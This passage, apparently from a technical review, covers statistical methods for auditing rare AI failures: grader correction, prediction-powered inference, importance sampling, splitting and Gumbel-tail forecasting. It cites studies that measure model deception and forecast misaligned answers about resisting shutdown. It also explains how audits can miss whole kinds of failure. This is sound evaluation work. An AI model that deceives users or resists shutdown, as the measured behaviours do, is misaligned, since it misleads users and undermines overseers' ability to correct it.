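Checking 5,000 unflagged replies will usually find no failures, but if auditors skip the unflagged replies, the failures the grader missed have no chance of entering the sample, and no weighting can make up for their absence. If auditors check only the flagged replies and confirm 90 failures, the log might contain 100 failures, of which the grader caught 90%, or 450 failures, of which it caught 20%. The checked replies could look the same in both cases.

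*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) recommends sampling both flagged and unflagged replies for checking, and sampling the unflagged ones more heavily where the grader is likely to have missed failures, such as among replies it nearly flagged. The other unflagged replies still need some chance of selection.

#### Mistakes by the human checkers

The weights also multiply reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly marked 0.1% of the 5,000 unflagged replies as failures, those five errors would count as about 1,000 failures and add 100 failures per 100,000 replies to the estimate. The auditor should therefore get a second opinion on any apparent failure in the unflagged sample.

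Human false-alarm rates can be much higher than 0.1%. On one of Pinterest's expert-labelled test sets, Dobi and colleagues found that a majority vote of three reviewers had a false-alarm rate 1.9 percentage points below that of a single reviewer, so the single reviewer's rate was at least 1.9%. The rate on ordinary content could be lower, because a test set may contain more borderline cases. Reviewers should also grade without seeing the automated verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict, which would have biased people towards agreeing with it.

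### Prediction-powered inference

Machine-learning researchers often combine human and automated grades with a method from 2023 called prediction-powered inference. Let gᵢ be 1 if the automated grader flags case i and 0 otherwise, and let yᵢ be the human grade on the same scale. The estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) · Σ gᵢ + (1/n) · Σ (yᵢ − gᵢ)

The first term, summed over all N cases, is the flagged rate. The second, summed over a random n cases that people have checked, corrects that rate by the grader's average error.

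Suppose an automated grader flags 6.2% of 100,000 replies. People check 1,000 of the replies at random and find 50 failures. The grader had flagged 60 of those 1,000, of which 45 were failures and 15 were good replies. It overcounted by 10 in 1,000, or one percentage point, and subtracting that from 6.2% gives a corrected failure rate of 5.2%. The standard error is about 0.45 points, compared with 0.69 from the human grades alone. Without the automated grader, people would have to grade about 2,400 replies to get an error that small.

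*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the formula for prediction-powered inference (PPI) is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) had already noted the connection. A later version, PPI++, multiplies the grader's contribution by a factor λ, chosen to minimise the variance. If the grader is useless, λ shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies on the human grades alone. Mozer shows that PPI++ matches another survey method, the generalized regression estimator.

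The estimate is unbiased even with a poor grader, but its precision depends on how often the grader and the people disagree. In the worked example, they disagree on 20 replies in 1,000, fewer than the 50 that are failures. In the rare-failure example, they disagree on 101 replies in 100,000, and only 10 are failures. In that case, plain prediction-powered inference is much less precise than an estimate that uses only the people's checks. The table compares the options for the million-reply log, where the true rate is 10 per 100,000 and people can check 6,090 replies.

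| How the auditor uses the human checks | Standard error, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Random sample, ignoring the automated grader | 13 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with all checks on good replies and s already known | 45 |
| Prediction-powered inference on a random sample | 41 |
| The same, with the best λ | 12 |
| Two-phase: every flagged reply and 5,000 unflagged ones | 4.5 |

The grader helps most when people use its flags to choose which replies to check. Kawano and colleagues give a form of the prediction-powered formula that applies the Horvitz-Thompson weight to each disagreement between the grader and a human checker. For this two-phase sample, their formula gives the same estimates as adding up the weights of the confirmed failures.

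*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) calculates how many human reviews an automated grader can replace when people check cases at random. If n\* human reviews would be enough without the grader, at least n\*(1 − R²) are still needed with it, however many cases it scores, where R² is the squared correlation between the human and automated grades. With an R² of 0.7 and 2,000 automated grades, 65 human reviews are enough instead of 200. In the rare-failure example, R² is only about 0.07, so the grader can replace at most about 7% of the human reviews, even though it catches nine failures in ten.

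All of this requires the auditor to control who or what gets checked. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) simulated ratings in which people skipped some kinds of content more often than others. The intervals from standard prediction-powered methods missed the true average far too often. Their method can correct for this if the auditor can model either the ratings or the skipping well enough.

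### The ASSERT study

These corrections assume that human grades are correct, but careful graders may disagree about what counts as a failure for behaviour such as deception. In August 2026, Fogliato and colleagues at Microsoft used ASSERT, a system that builds and runs an audit from a written specification, to measure how much the choice of what counts as a failure matters.

Each of the study's 24 cells paired a deceptive behaviour, such as fabricating evidence, with a situation, such as a user who states a false premise. Grok 4.3, a model from xAI, wrote five scenarios for each cell and then played the user in conversations of up to six turns with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A second copy of GPT-5.5 graded the 120 transcripts on ten criteria and failed any transcript that broke an applicable criterion. By this measure, GPT-5.5 complied in 82% of transcripts.

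The researchers then gave the same 120 transcripts to other graders. Compliance was 80% when graded by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 95% when graded by Grok 4.3, so the estimated failure rate ranged from 5% to 20%. An ordinary 95% interval around the first grader's compliance result runs from about 74% to 88%, because it accounts for sampling error but not for the choice of grader.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 agreed less than their totals suggest. They gave different verdicts on 26 of the 120 transcripts, and both failed only 10 of the 36 that at least one of them failed. Opus 4.7 was more likely to object when the model backed down under pressure, while GPT-5.5 objected more to literal errors of fact. They still disagreed when asked for one overall verdict instead of ten separate ones.

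The choice of grader also changed which model looked most honest.

| Grader | Compliance of GPT-5.5 | Compliance of Opus 4.7 | Compliance of Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

Compliance rose from 82% to above 90% when GPT-5.5 played the simulated user instead of Grok 4.3. Fogliato and colleagues caution that a higher rate may mean only that the simulated user gave the model fewer chances to deceive. The grader's instructions also changed the result. Compliance was about 80% when the grader was told to fail transcripts on any plausible evidence, and over 90% when it was told to require unambiguous evidence. By comparison, grading the same transcripts five more times gave 81% to 83%, and generating new conversations from the same scenarios gave 82% to 87%.

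Deception may be unusually hard to grade. In a similar test of whether models infer sensitive facts about users, none of the changes moved the overall rate by more than about 6 points. For responses to people in crisis, the style of questioning mattered more than the grader, and the worst style differed from a natural mixture by over 30 points.

Fogliato and colleagues state that the rate describes only the transcripts that their scenarios, simulated user and test procedure would produce. More transcripts would make the rate more precise but would not make it apply to anything else. They write in their configuration file that "deployment prevalence requires deployment data". To extend the rate to real users, an auditor would need to define that population and justify applying the test results to it.

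### Measuring rule-breaking content at Pinterest

Online platforms have this kind of data and have worked on the problem for years. Dobi and colleagues describe a system at Pinterest that estimates prevalence, the share of each day's views that went to content breaking a given rule. It counts views because a post that breaks a rule does more damage when more people see it.

Each day the system draws a random sample of the posts that people viewed, favouring those with many views or a high risk score from another model. Every post in the sampling frame has some chance of selection, and weights correct for the unequal chances. A language model then labels the whole sample, typically 10,000 to 100,000 posts per rule. People check a random subsample, drawn using the same design regardless of the model's label, so the team can estimate both false alarms and misses for the content that users saw.

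The team doesn't usually apply the Rogan-Gladen correction, because an uncertain estimate of the false-alarm rate would add noise to the daily figures. It applies the correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the grader's bias approaches the smallest change the team wants to detect. This is sensible, but the first condition is hard to check when violations are very rare. If measured prevalence were 0.109%, the team would need about 27,500 confirmed harmless posts with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate was below a tenth of the measured prevalence.

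Because false alarms inflate low rates, the team checks a sudden rise before accepting it as real. It relabels the same posts and sends those that most affect the estimate to experts. Dobi and colleagues report that the system can typically detect changes in weekly prevalence equal to 5% to 6.5% of the average. They keep the prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how much of each figure might come from false alarms.

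A new grader could easily cause a larger change than that. On the test set for one rule, different models and prompts had false-alarm rates ranging from 2.7 percentage points below a single human reviewer's to 4.5 points above it. The team therefore keeps the same model version where it can and tests every update against expert labels.

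## Oversampling likely failures and weighting them back

Two-phase sampling requires running the model on every case before choosing which outputs to check. When runs are expensive, an auditor can instead use importance sampling, which means choosing in advance which cases to run, favouring those that look likely to fail, and weighting the results to correct for that choice. Neyman allocation similarly varies the chance of selection between strata, but importance sampling can give each case its own chance.

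### The estimator and the ideal proposal

The failure rate is the weighted average p = Σ w(x) · f(x), in which w(x) is a case's share of the population and f(x) its chance of failure. Suppose the auditor draws cases with different probabilities q(x), which statisticians call the proposal. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ q(x) · [w(x)/q(x)] · f(x)

The right-hand side is now an average over cases drawn from the proposal, so the auditor can estimate it from n such draws:

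p̂ = (1/n) · Σ yᵢ · w(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the proposal draws a case 50 times as often as it occurs in the population, a failure on that case counts as a fiftieth of a failure. Over repeated samples the estimate averages to p, as long as q(x) is above zero for every case in the population on which the model could fail. The auditor may leave out cases the model can't fail on, but seldom knows which those are.

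If the model always fails on some cases and never on the others, the ideal proposal draws only failing cases, in proportion to their shares:

q\*(x) = w(x) · f(x)/p

Every draw is then a failure with a weight of exactly p, so a single draw gives the failure rate with no error. Nobody can use this proposal, because it requires knowing p in advance, but practical methods are designed to approximate it. When a model fails on some inputs only some of the time, the variance is lowest when q(x) is proportional to w(x) · √f(x), the same square root as in Neyman allocation.

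The auditor must also be able to calculate w(x)/q(x), which is easy for prompts from a log or a template but much harder for prompts that a language model wrote.

### Effective sample size and defensive mixing

A few very large weights can dominate the estimate. The usual check is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ ωᵢ)² / Σ ωᵢ²

where ωᵢ is the weight w(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) of each failure in the sample. If 100 failures all have the same weight, the effective sample size is 100. If one of them has a weight of 100 and the other 99 have a weight of 1, it is only about 4, because the estimate depends mostly on one case.

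In defensive mixing, auditors limit the weights by taking a fixed share λ of the draws from the original distribution and the rest from the proposal. No weight can then exceed 1/λ, and the variance can be at most about 1/λ times that of ordinary random sampling. If half the draws come from the original distribution, the variance can at most roughly double.

Suppose a log holds a million requests, of which 10,000 ask about medicine doses, and the model fails on 1,000 requests in total. The auditor expects the failures to be concentrated in the dose questions, and so samples 1,500 requests from them and 1,500 from the whole log. Each failure on a dose question has a weight of about 0.02, and any other failure has a weight of 2. If all 1,000 failures are on dose questions, the variance of the estimated failure rate is 53 times lower than with simple random sampling. If 100 of the failures are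 on other requests, it is only 4.6 times lower, and almost all the remaining variance comes from those 100. The size of the gain therefore depends on whether the auditor can predict nearly all of the failures rather than just most of them.

### Learning where a model fails

An auditor who doesn't know in advance which inputs are likely to fail can learn a proposal distribution from observed failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* for school maths problems, using nine templates with about 100,000 versions each. They tested three small models and took the majority answer from several runs on each problem.

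The failures were very unevenly spread. One template asks how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue, given the total and two fractions. The fraction of blue balls could take 31 values, but about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model run at low reasoning effort, involved 2/7. In one failure, the model calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

The researchers used the cross-entropy method, which dates from the 1990s:

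1. Start with every value in every gap equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of problems, run the model and keep the failures.
3. For each gap, calculate the share of failures that had each value, using the importance weights to undo any oversampling so far.
4. Move the proposal a tenth of the way towards those shares.
5. Repeat for ten rounds, mix in the original distribution, and estimate the failure rate with the importance sampling formula.

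If the value 2/7 accounts for 82% of failures, its chance of selection rises from 3% to about 11% after one round and 55% after ten. The method adjusts each gap separately, so when a failure needs a particular combination of values, it can waste draws on problems that have only one of them.

The largest saving was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, on a template about harvesting fruit. With a majority vote over 16 runs, importance sampling needed 156 times fewer problems than uniform sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. The saving was 2.75-fold with eight votes and 1.06-fold with four. As in the medicine example, scattered failures seem to have limited the gain with fewer votes. With eight votes, about 81% of failures involved the number 35, but with 16 votes nearly all of them came from multiplying 35 by 43.

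Across the 17 combinations of model and template that still had failures at the highest number of votes, the median saving was about 4.6-fold when a tenth of the draws came from the original distribution. An auditor may save somewhat less, because Kim and colleagues took the best results over many batch sizes and kept only settings whose intervals had close to the right coverage. They could check the coverage because they had estimated the true rates from a billion resampled results. They also expect the method to be less effective without voting, and most users see a single answer instead of a 16-vote majority.

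The researchers excluded nine of the 27 pairs of model and template because the model had no failures on about 100,000 problems. The cross-entropy method uses failures to update its proposal, so a batch without any leaves the proposal unchanged. The lowest rate they estimated from observed failures was 0.017%, which is 17 times the "five nines" rate of 0.001% in the title. The method makes estimates more precise once failures are common enough to find, but an auditor of a very reliable model may never find enough of them to use it.

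### Splitting a small probability into larger ones

Splitting methods approach a rare failure in stages. If each stage is a stricter version of the one before, the chance of reaching the last is a product:

P(failure) = P(stage 1) · P(stage 2 | stage 1) · … · P(failure | last stage)

An auditor can estimate each of the factors from a modest sample, even if their product is tiny. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied this approach to models that produce extremely long responses. Their system, RareTrap, needs only a model's responses, so it also works on commercial models.

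For Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, at high reasoning effort, a failure was a response of at least 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). RareTrap first ran 1,000 random prompts and kept the tenth with the longest responses, which were all at least 878 tokens long. It made small random changes to those prompts, rejecting any change whose response fell below 878 tokens, until it again had 1,000. The longest tenth of these reached 1,719 tokens. Another round raised the threshold to 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the final set reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore

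0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335, or about 1 in 3,000

The run took 3,700 evaluations. Direct sampling would have found about one failure in that many. If the 1,000 prompts at each stage were independent, the standard error would be about 17% of the estimate, and direct sampling would need about 103,000 evaluations to match it. The real error is probably larger, because many prompts in the later stages are slight variations on the same few earlier prompts.

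The rate applies to a very unusual population of prompts. RareTrap draws 200 random numbers, converts them to 40 points in the space where a small language model represents its vocabulary, and picks the nearest token to each point. The procedure does not ensure that the tokens form a sensible request, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude.

Using a different small model to define the prompts changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, the estimated rate of extreme repetition was 5.0% with one prompt source and 0.09% with another. Eshra and colleagues call these controlled reference measures, "not estimates of deployment prevalence". The measures are useful for comparing models on the same prompts, but an auditor would need to apply the splitting procedure to a realistic population before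 drawing any conclusions about users.

In four configurations where the team also sampled directly, the average estimate from five RareTrap runs fell inside the 95% interval from direct sampling. The team limits its accuracy claims to the range of probabilities in those comparisons.

Splitting also needs a score that rises as the model approaches a failure. Response length is an obvious choice for overlong responses, but there may be no natural score for an agent that either deletes a database or doesn't. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) apply splitting to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of searching through text. They estimate the chance that a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice, so they can use the model's score for that token to measure how close each set of activations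 is to that outcome. This worked on tiny models with one to four layers, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. A harmful plan spread over many messages would be much harder to score.

### Estimating rare outputs from a single prompt

The methods above vary the input. Other methods keep the input fixed and estimate how often the model's random choice of words leads to a failure. In the failure-rate formula, this is f(x), the elicitation probability of a single input x.

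Most of these methods sample from a modified model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) shift a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. They mix the modified model's word choices with those of the original, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it. On a set of 313 harmful questions, their estimates generally matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer outputs.

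Direct sampling with only one answer per question can badly understate what a model might do. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, answered 1.6% of the test questions harmfully when it gave its single most likely answer to each. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, 74% had received at least one harmful answer.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead retrain the model's weights to make the event more common. They estimated probabilities as low as 1 in a billion, using GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma-2. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million that were easy to verify, such as whether particular tokens appeared, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. The errors were still large. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate,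 95% of estimates for a typical event fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. This may be accurate enough to distinguish 1 in a million from 1 in a billion, but not to tell whether an update halved the rate.

#### Copying promising partial outputs

Weighted ensemble sampling leaves the model unchanged. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many outputs at once and pause them at intervals. At each pause, they copy partial outputs that look likely to end in failure, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights so that each group of outputs keeps the same total weight.

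Suppose 100 partial outputs each have a weight of 1%, and two of them look worrying. The method might continue with 50 copies of the worrying pair, weighted at 0.04% each, and 50 of the others, weighted at 1.96% each. If five of the worrying copies end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 0.2%. The estimate is unbiased however the method groups the outputs, although bad grouping makes it very noisy.

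In a test with toxic stories, direct sampling put the true rate at 1.24 in 100,000. One version, run 40 times with 14,336 samples per run, gave an average estimate of 1.25 in 100,000, but the standard deviation between runs was 2.07 in 100,000, so a single run could easily be far off. Measured by variance, this version was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling. A version that grouped the partial outputs at random had a much higher effective sample size (4,085, compared with 751), yet it estimated the rate as zero in 91% of runs.

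#### Measuring a failure where it is common

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, study failures that further training has made rare. In their main example, training taught Qwen3-8B to compare secret codes in a way that doesn't leak information through timing, and the model fails when it reverts to the ordinary comparison. ALE compares the word probabilities of the models before and after that training, and exaggerates the difference in the opposite direction until failures are common enough to count. It then estimates how quickly the failure rate changes as the exaggeration increases, and extrapolates back to the original models.

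Of 41 ALE estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count. Each batch required about 1,000 graded outputs, and the lowest rates were a few in 100,000. This is impressive for such small samples. However, all the tests used one base model and fixed prompts for short pieces of code. An auditor needs the full word probabilities of both models, which only the developer has for most commercial systems.

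#### From one prompt to many

None of these estimates is a failure rate for a population of requests. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each harmful question. For one question, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst rewording. They therefore treat a single prompt as a poor guide to behaviour in use, and combine estimates from many prompts, partly to make extreme-value forecasts. Neither repeated runs nor an exact f(x) for each prompt can make up for having too few prompts.

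### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

Importance sampling can also miss a whole type of failure, and the estimate may then look very precise. Suppose a model fails on 0.10% of requests, giving wrong doses on 0.04% and leaking passwords on 0.06%. An auditor who knows only about the dose failures builds a proposal distribution in which half of all draws are dose failures and one in a million is a password failure.

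With 3,000 draws, there is a 99.7% chance that no password failure appears. The estimate is then about 0.04%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.039% to 0.041%. In the remaining 0.3% of samples, a password failure appears with a weight of 600, and the estimate is about 20%. The estimates still average 0.10%, the true rate, so the method is unbiased, but nearly every auditor who used it would report less than half that rate.

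Defensive mixing helps, as the table shows for different shares of draws from the original distribution.

| Share of draws from the original distribution | Chance of drawing a password failure | Typical estimate with none | Typical estimate with one | True standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% | 0.04% | 20% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 17% | 0.04% | 0.37% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 59% | 0.04% | 0.11% | 0.063 |
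| 100% (simple random sampling) | 83% | 0.04% | 0.07% | 0.058 |

A 10% mix prevents the most extreme estimates, but it misses the password failures 83% of the time and has a larger standard error than simple random sampling. The effective sample size does not reveal this problem, because the dose failures all have the same weight. Yang and colleagues treat it as a check on the observed weights and note that a finite set of runs can miss the rare, large errors.

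A cautious auditor can calculate a separate bound for failures that the proposal was not built to find. With a 10% mix, about 300 of the 3,000 draws come from the original distribution. If none of them is an unexpected failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such failures is about 1%. The other 2,700 draws barely affect this bound, because they come from inputs the auditor already suspected. Bounding unexpected failures at 0.1% would take about 3,000 draws from the original distribution, the same number as without importance sampling.

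Reichherzer and colleagues found real cases of this problem. For one coding task, direct sampling found 21 failures, a rate of about 1.2 in 10,000. None of the failing programs appeared among the amplified model's failures. Reweighting the amplified failures gave an estimate 77 times too low, with a 95% interval of only 0.8% to 2% of the direct rate. On another task with the same problem, the estimate was 11 times too high, probably because one rare failure happened to appear with a large weight.

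ALE's extrapolation was much closer in both cases, at 1.31 and 0.86 times the direct rates. But it was too low by a factor of 8 for a slightly later version of the trained model on the second task. It was too high by a factor of 5 for an earlier version on the first task, even though reweighting worked well there and the amplified model had written most of the failing programs. A large gap between the two estimates is a useful warning, but an auditor can't tell which is right without the direct count that both are meant to replace.

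Changing the definition of a failure can have the same effect. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score at which a story counted as a failure, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000, and reused their samples to estimate the new rate. Two methods built around the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had rarely sampled the milder stories. Estimates from four versions of weighted ensemble sampling were off by 1% to 14%.

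In the extreme case, the search finds no failures and the estimated probability is zero. Parulekar and Liu point out that this often happens when importance sampling over text is used for the rarest outputs. They argue that the choice of estimator should depend on how harmful overestimates and underestimates would be. When the penalties for the two were similar, their splitting method beat its main rival on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. The rival, which tends to overestimate, could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. If a failure could be catastrophic, overestimating its probability tenfold is usually safer than underestimating it.

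Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of rare failures without finding one. If a failure required 20 internal features to be active at once, and each was independently active 1% of the time, its probability would be 1 in 10⁴⁰, far too low for any search to find an example. The main difficulty is justifying the assumption of independence. When the Center described this work, its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments.

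### How surveys handle rare groups

Survey statisticians often oversample small groups, usually to learn about the groups themselves. Suppose a health survey of 1,000 people takes 500 from a minority that makes up 10% of the population, five times as many as a proportional sample would. If the two groups vary equally, the effective sample size formula, applied here to the whole sample, shows that the survey's estimates for the whole population are about as precise as those from a proportional sample of 610 people. An AI auditor can accept the same loss of precision to get a usable failure rate for Welsh speakers.

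Ecologists face a harder problem with rare animals, because they don't know where the animals are. Adaptive cluster sampling, which the statistician Steven Thompson introduced in 1990, starts with a random sample of map squares. If a square contains the animal, the surveyors also search its neighbours, and they continue outwards until they reach empty squares. To avoid counting crowded areas too heavily, they replace the count in each starting square with the average count per square in the occupied cluster around it, and then average over the starting squares.

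An auditor could do the same with a log by treating conversations with similar text as neighbours. If one conversation is a neighbour of another, the reverse must also be true, so the auditor could define neighbours by a fixed distance but not by listing each conversation's ten nearest. The auditor would find many more examples of each failure, which would help developers fix it.

For a yes-or-no failure, however, the standard estimate of the failure rate wouldn't improve. Every conversation in a cluster of failures is a failure, so the cluster's average is 1, the same as the starting conversation's value. Averaging helps ecologists because the number of animals varies from square to square, and it could help an auditor who scores each failure by severity. But neither the ecologists nor the auditor can learn anything about a cluster that contains none of their starting points.

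## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in the sample

An auditor who runs a model once on each of 999 random queries and finds no failures can bound the failure rate at about 0.3%. That bound allows for about 300 failures over 100,000 queries in use. It is the same whether the model came close to failing many times or not at all. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near misses to forecast how a model will behave over far more queries than anyone tested.

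### Measuring how close each query comes to failure

The method starts from each query's elicitation probability, which is the f(x) in the formula for the failure rate and is written p from here on. A single run shows only a pass or a failure, but p can distinguish a query that fails once in 1,000 runs from one that fails once in a billion, even though both will almost certainly pass a single test.

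Jones and colleagues measured a query's probability of producing a failure in three ways. The first, which takes the least computation, is to choose one sentence that would count as a failure and calculate the model's probability of producing exactly that sentence. This takes a single pass through the model and works for extremely small probabilities, but it ignores every other way of saying the same thing. The second is to calculate the probability of one key word in the sentence, given the words before it. The third is to run the query many times and count the failures, which is closest to what an auditor wants to know but takes a lot of computation. With 100 runs per query, most queries with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 would show no failures. Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs, but the version Angell and colleagues use needs access to the model's weights.

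### Extending a line through the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method. All logarithms are natural.

1. Draw M queries at random from the population the model will meet, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Give the i-th highest an estimated survival of S = i/(M + 1), which is the share of all queries that score at least as high.
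4. Fit the line log S = aψ + b to these ten points by least squares.
5. For a deployment of n queries, set S = 1/n, solve for ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and convert the answer back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The result, Q(n), is the elicitation probability that one query in n is expected to exceed.

Suppose an auditor tests 999 queries. The highest elicitation probability is 1 in 1,000, the tenth highest is 1 in 100,000, and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. The fit gives a = −4.51 and b = −15.62.

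| One query in | Score ψ | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.44 | 0.001% | Tenth-highest query tested |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% | Highest query tested |
| 10,000 | −1.42 | 1.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.91 | 8.3% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −0.40 | 22% | Forecast |

A straight line on this scale means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor, here 0.6.

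Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities, including worst-query risk and behaviour frequency. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, forecast as Q(n). In the example, it is 8.3% for 100,000 queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a threshold. For a threshold of 10%, it is about 1 in 140,000.

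Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If the line also describes the lower-scoring queries, the aggregate risk for 100,000 queries would be about 58%. This is much higher than the worst-query risk because many small chances add up. The overall failure rate would be about 9 per million, compared with an average elicitation probability of about 2 per million for the 999 tested queries. More than four-fifths of the overall rate would come from queries rarer than 1 in 1,000, so the estimate depends mostly on the extrapolated part of the line.

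With only ten points, the top one has a lot of influence on the forecast. If the worst query in the example had an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, and the other nine stayed the same, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 8.3% to about 43%.

#### Why the scores might follow a line

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a line. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample tends towards one of three standard shapes. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, whose survival function is

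S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ−μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(ψ−μ)/β) for large ψ

where μ sets the location and β the spread. Taking logs gives log S ≈ −(ψ − μ)/β, which is a straight line. Jones and colleagues motivate the Gumbel shape by analogy with scaling laws, the regular improvements that developers see as they train models with more computing power. That is suggestive at best, so the case for the line rests mainly on how well the forecasts do.

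### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments tested whether models would give out information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers made forecasts from evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results on separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, two older Anthropic models, and the base models behind them. They mostly used the probability that a model would output one fixed sentence.

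The Gumbel-tail forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so relies on ordinary queries to predict extreme ones. The forecast's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for the baseline.

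A factor of ten is a wide margin. If the 72% within it and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the forecasts' average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude, but the baseline's by only 0.08.

Jones and colleagues note that an unbiased method should be too low half the time, so 34% suggests a tendency to overestimate. This tendency is probably stronger than that comparison implies, because the worst of n queries would exceed even the exact value of Q(n) about 63% of the time.

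The advantage over the baseline was much larger for behaviour frequency, where the average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the baseline. For aggregate risk over as many as 500,000 queries, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling, with 100 to 500 outputs per query. The average error in worst-query risk was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, though these deployments had at most 10,000 queries. When no evaluation query failed more than half the time but some deployment query did, the forecast correctly exceeded one half in 75% of cases. The experiment covered only substances where some queries failed often enough to measure. A query with no failures in 500 runs has an estimated p of zero and a score of minus infinity, so the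 method needs at least ten queries that have each failed at least once.

The researchers also tested ordinary use, with 100,000 system prompts (the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts) and 107 multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting shutdown. They forecast how likely the model was to choose the misaligned answer under the worst system prompt. Their forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. An auditor would most need a forecast when no system prompt in the evaluation set had raised the probability of a misaligned answer above one half, and in those cases the error was 14 points for the forecasts and 18 for the baseline.

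Angell and colleagues point out that the fixed sentence in the main experiments is only a stand-in for harmful output in general. In their own study, they estimated the chance that each reworded question would produce any harmful response, then used a random 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest probabilities among the rest. The predictions were close, but this was a much easier test than forecasting for a deployment a hundred times larger. The random split put rewordings of the same question in both groups, and the group to be predicted was only about twice as large as the other.

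### Where the forecast error comes from

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, set out two assumptions behind the forecast. The tail must stay straight all the way to the deployment size. The evaluation set must also include the kinds of query that will produce the worst scores in use. They then split the forecast error, measured on the score scale, into parts:

forecast − actual worst score = noise + curvature − missing inputs + remainder

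The noise term exists even if the tail is straight. The method treats the worst of 999 queries as a one-in-1,000 query, but by luck it may be a one-in-300 or a one-in-5,000 query. With ten scores, this noise does not average to zero, and it usually makes the forecast too high. For a deployment 100 times the size of the evaluation set, the average forecast equals the expected worst score of a deployment about 460 times the size of the evaluation set. If the true tail followed the line in the worked example, forecasts for 100,000 queries would average about 21% and the actual worst query about 11%, with both averages taken on the score scale. An auditor can remove the bias by changing the estimated survivals in step 3, but this does not remove the scatter in the forecasts.

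The abstract of an earlier version, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, described this over-prediction as favourable to safety. The latest version is more cautious, because the size of the overestimate depends on the tail and the sample, which makes it unreliable as a safety margin.

The curvature term can have either sign. The forecast is too high if high scores become rare faster than a straight line implies, perhaps because they are close to some upper limit, and too low if they become rare more slowly.

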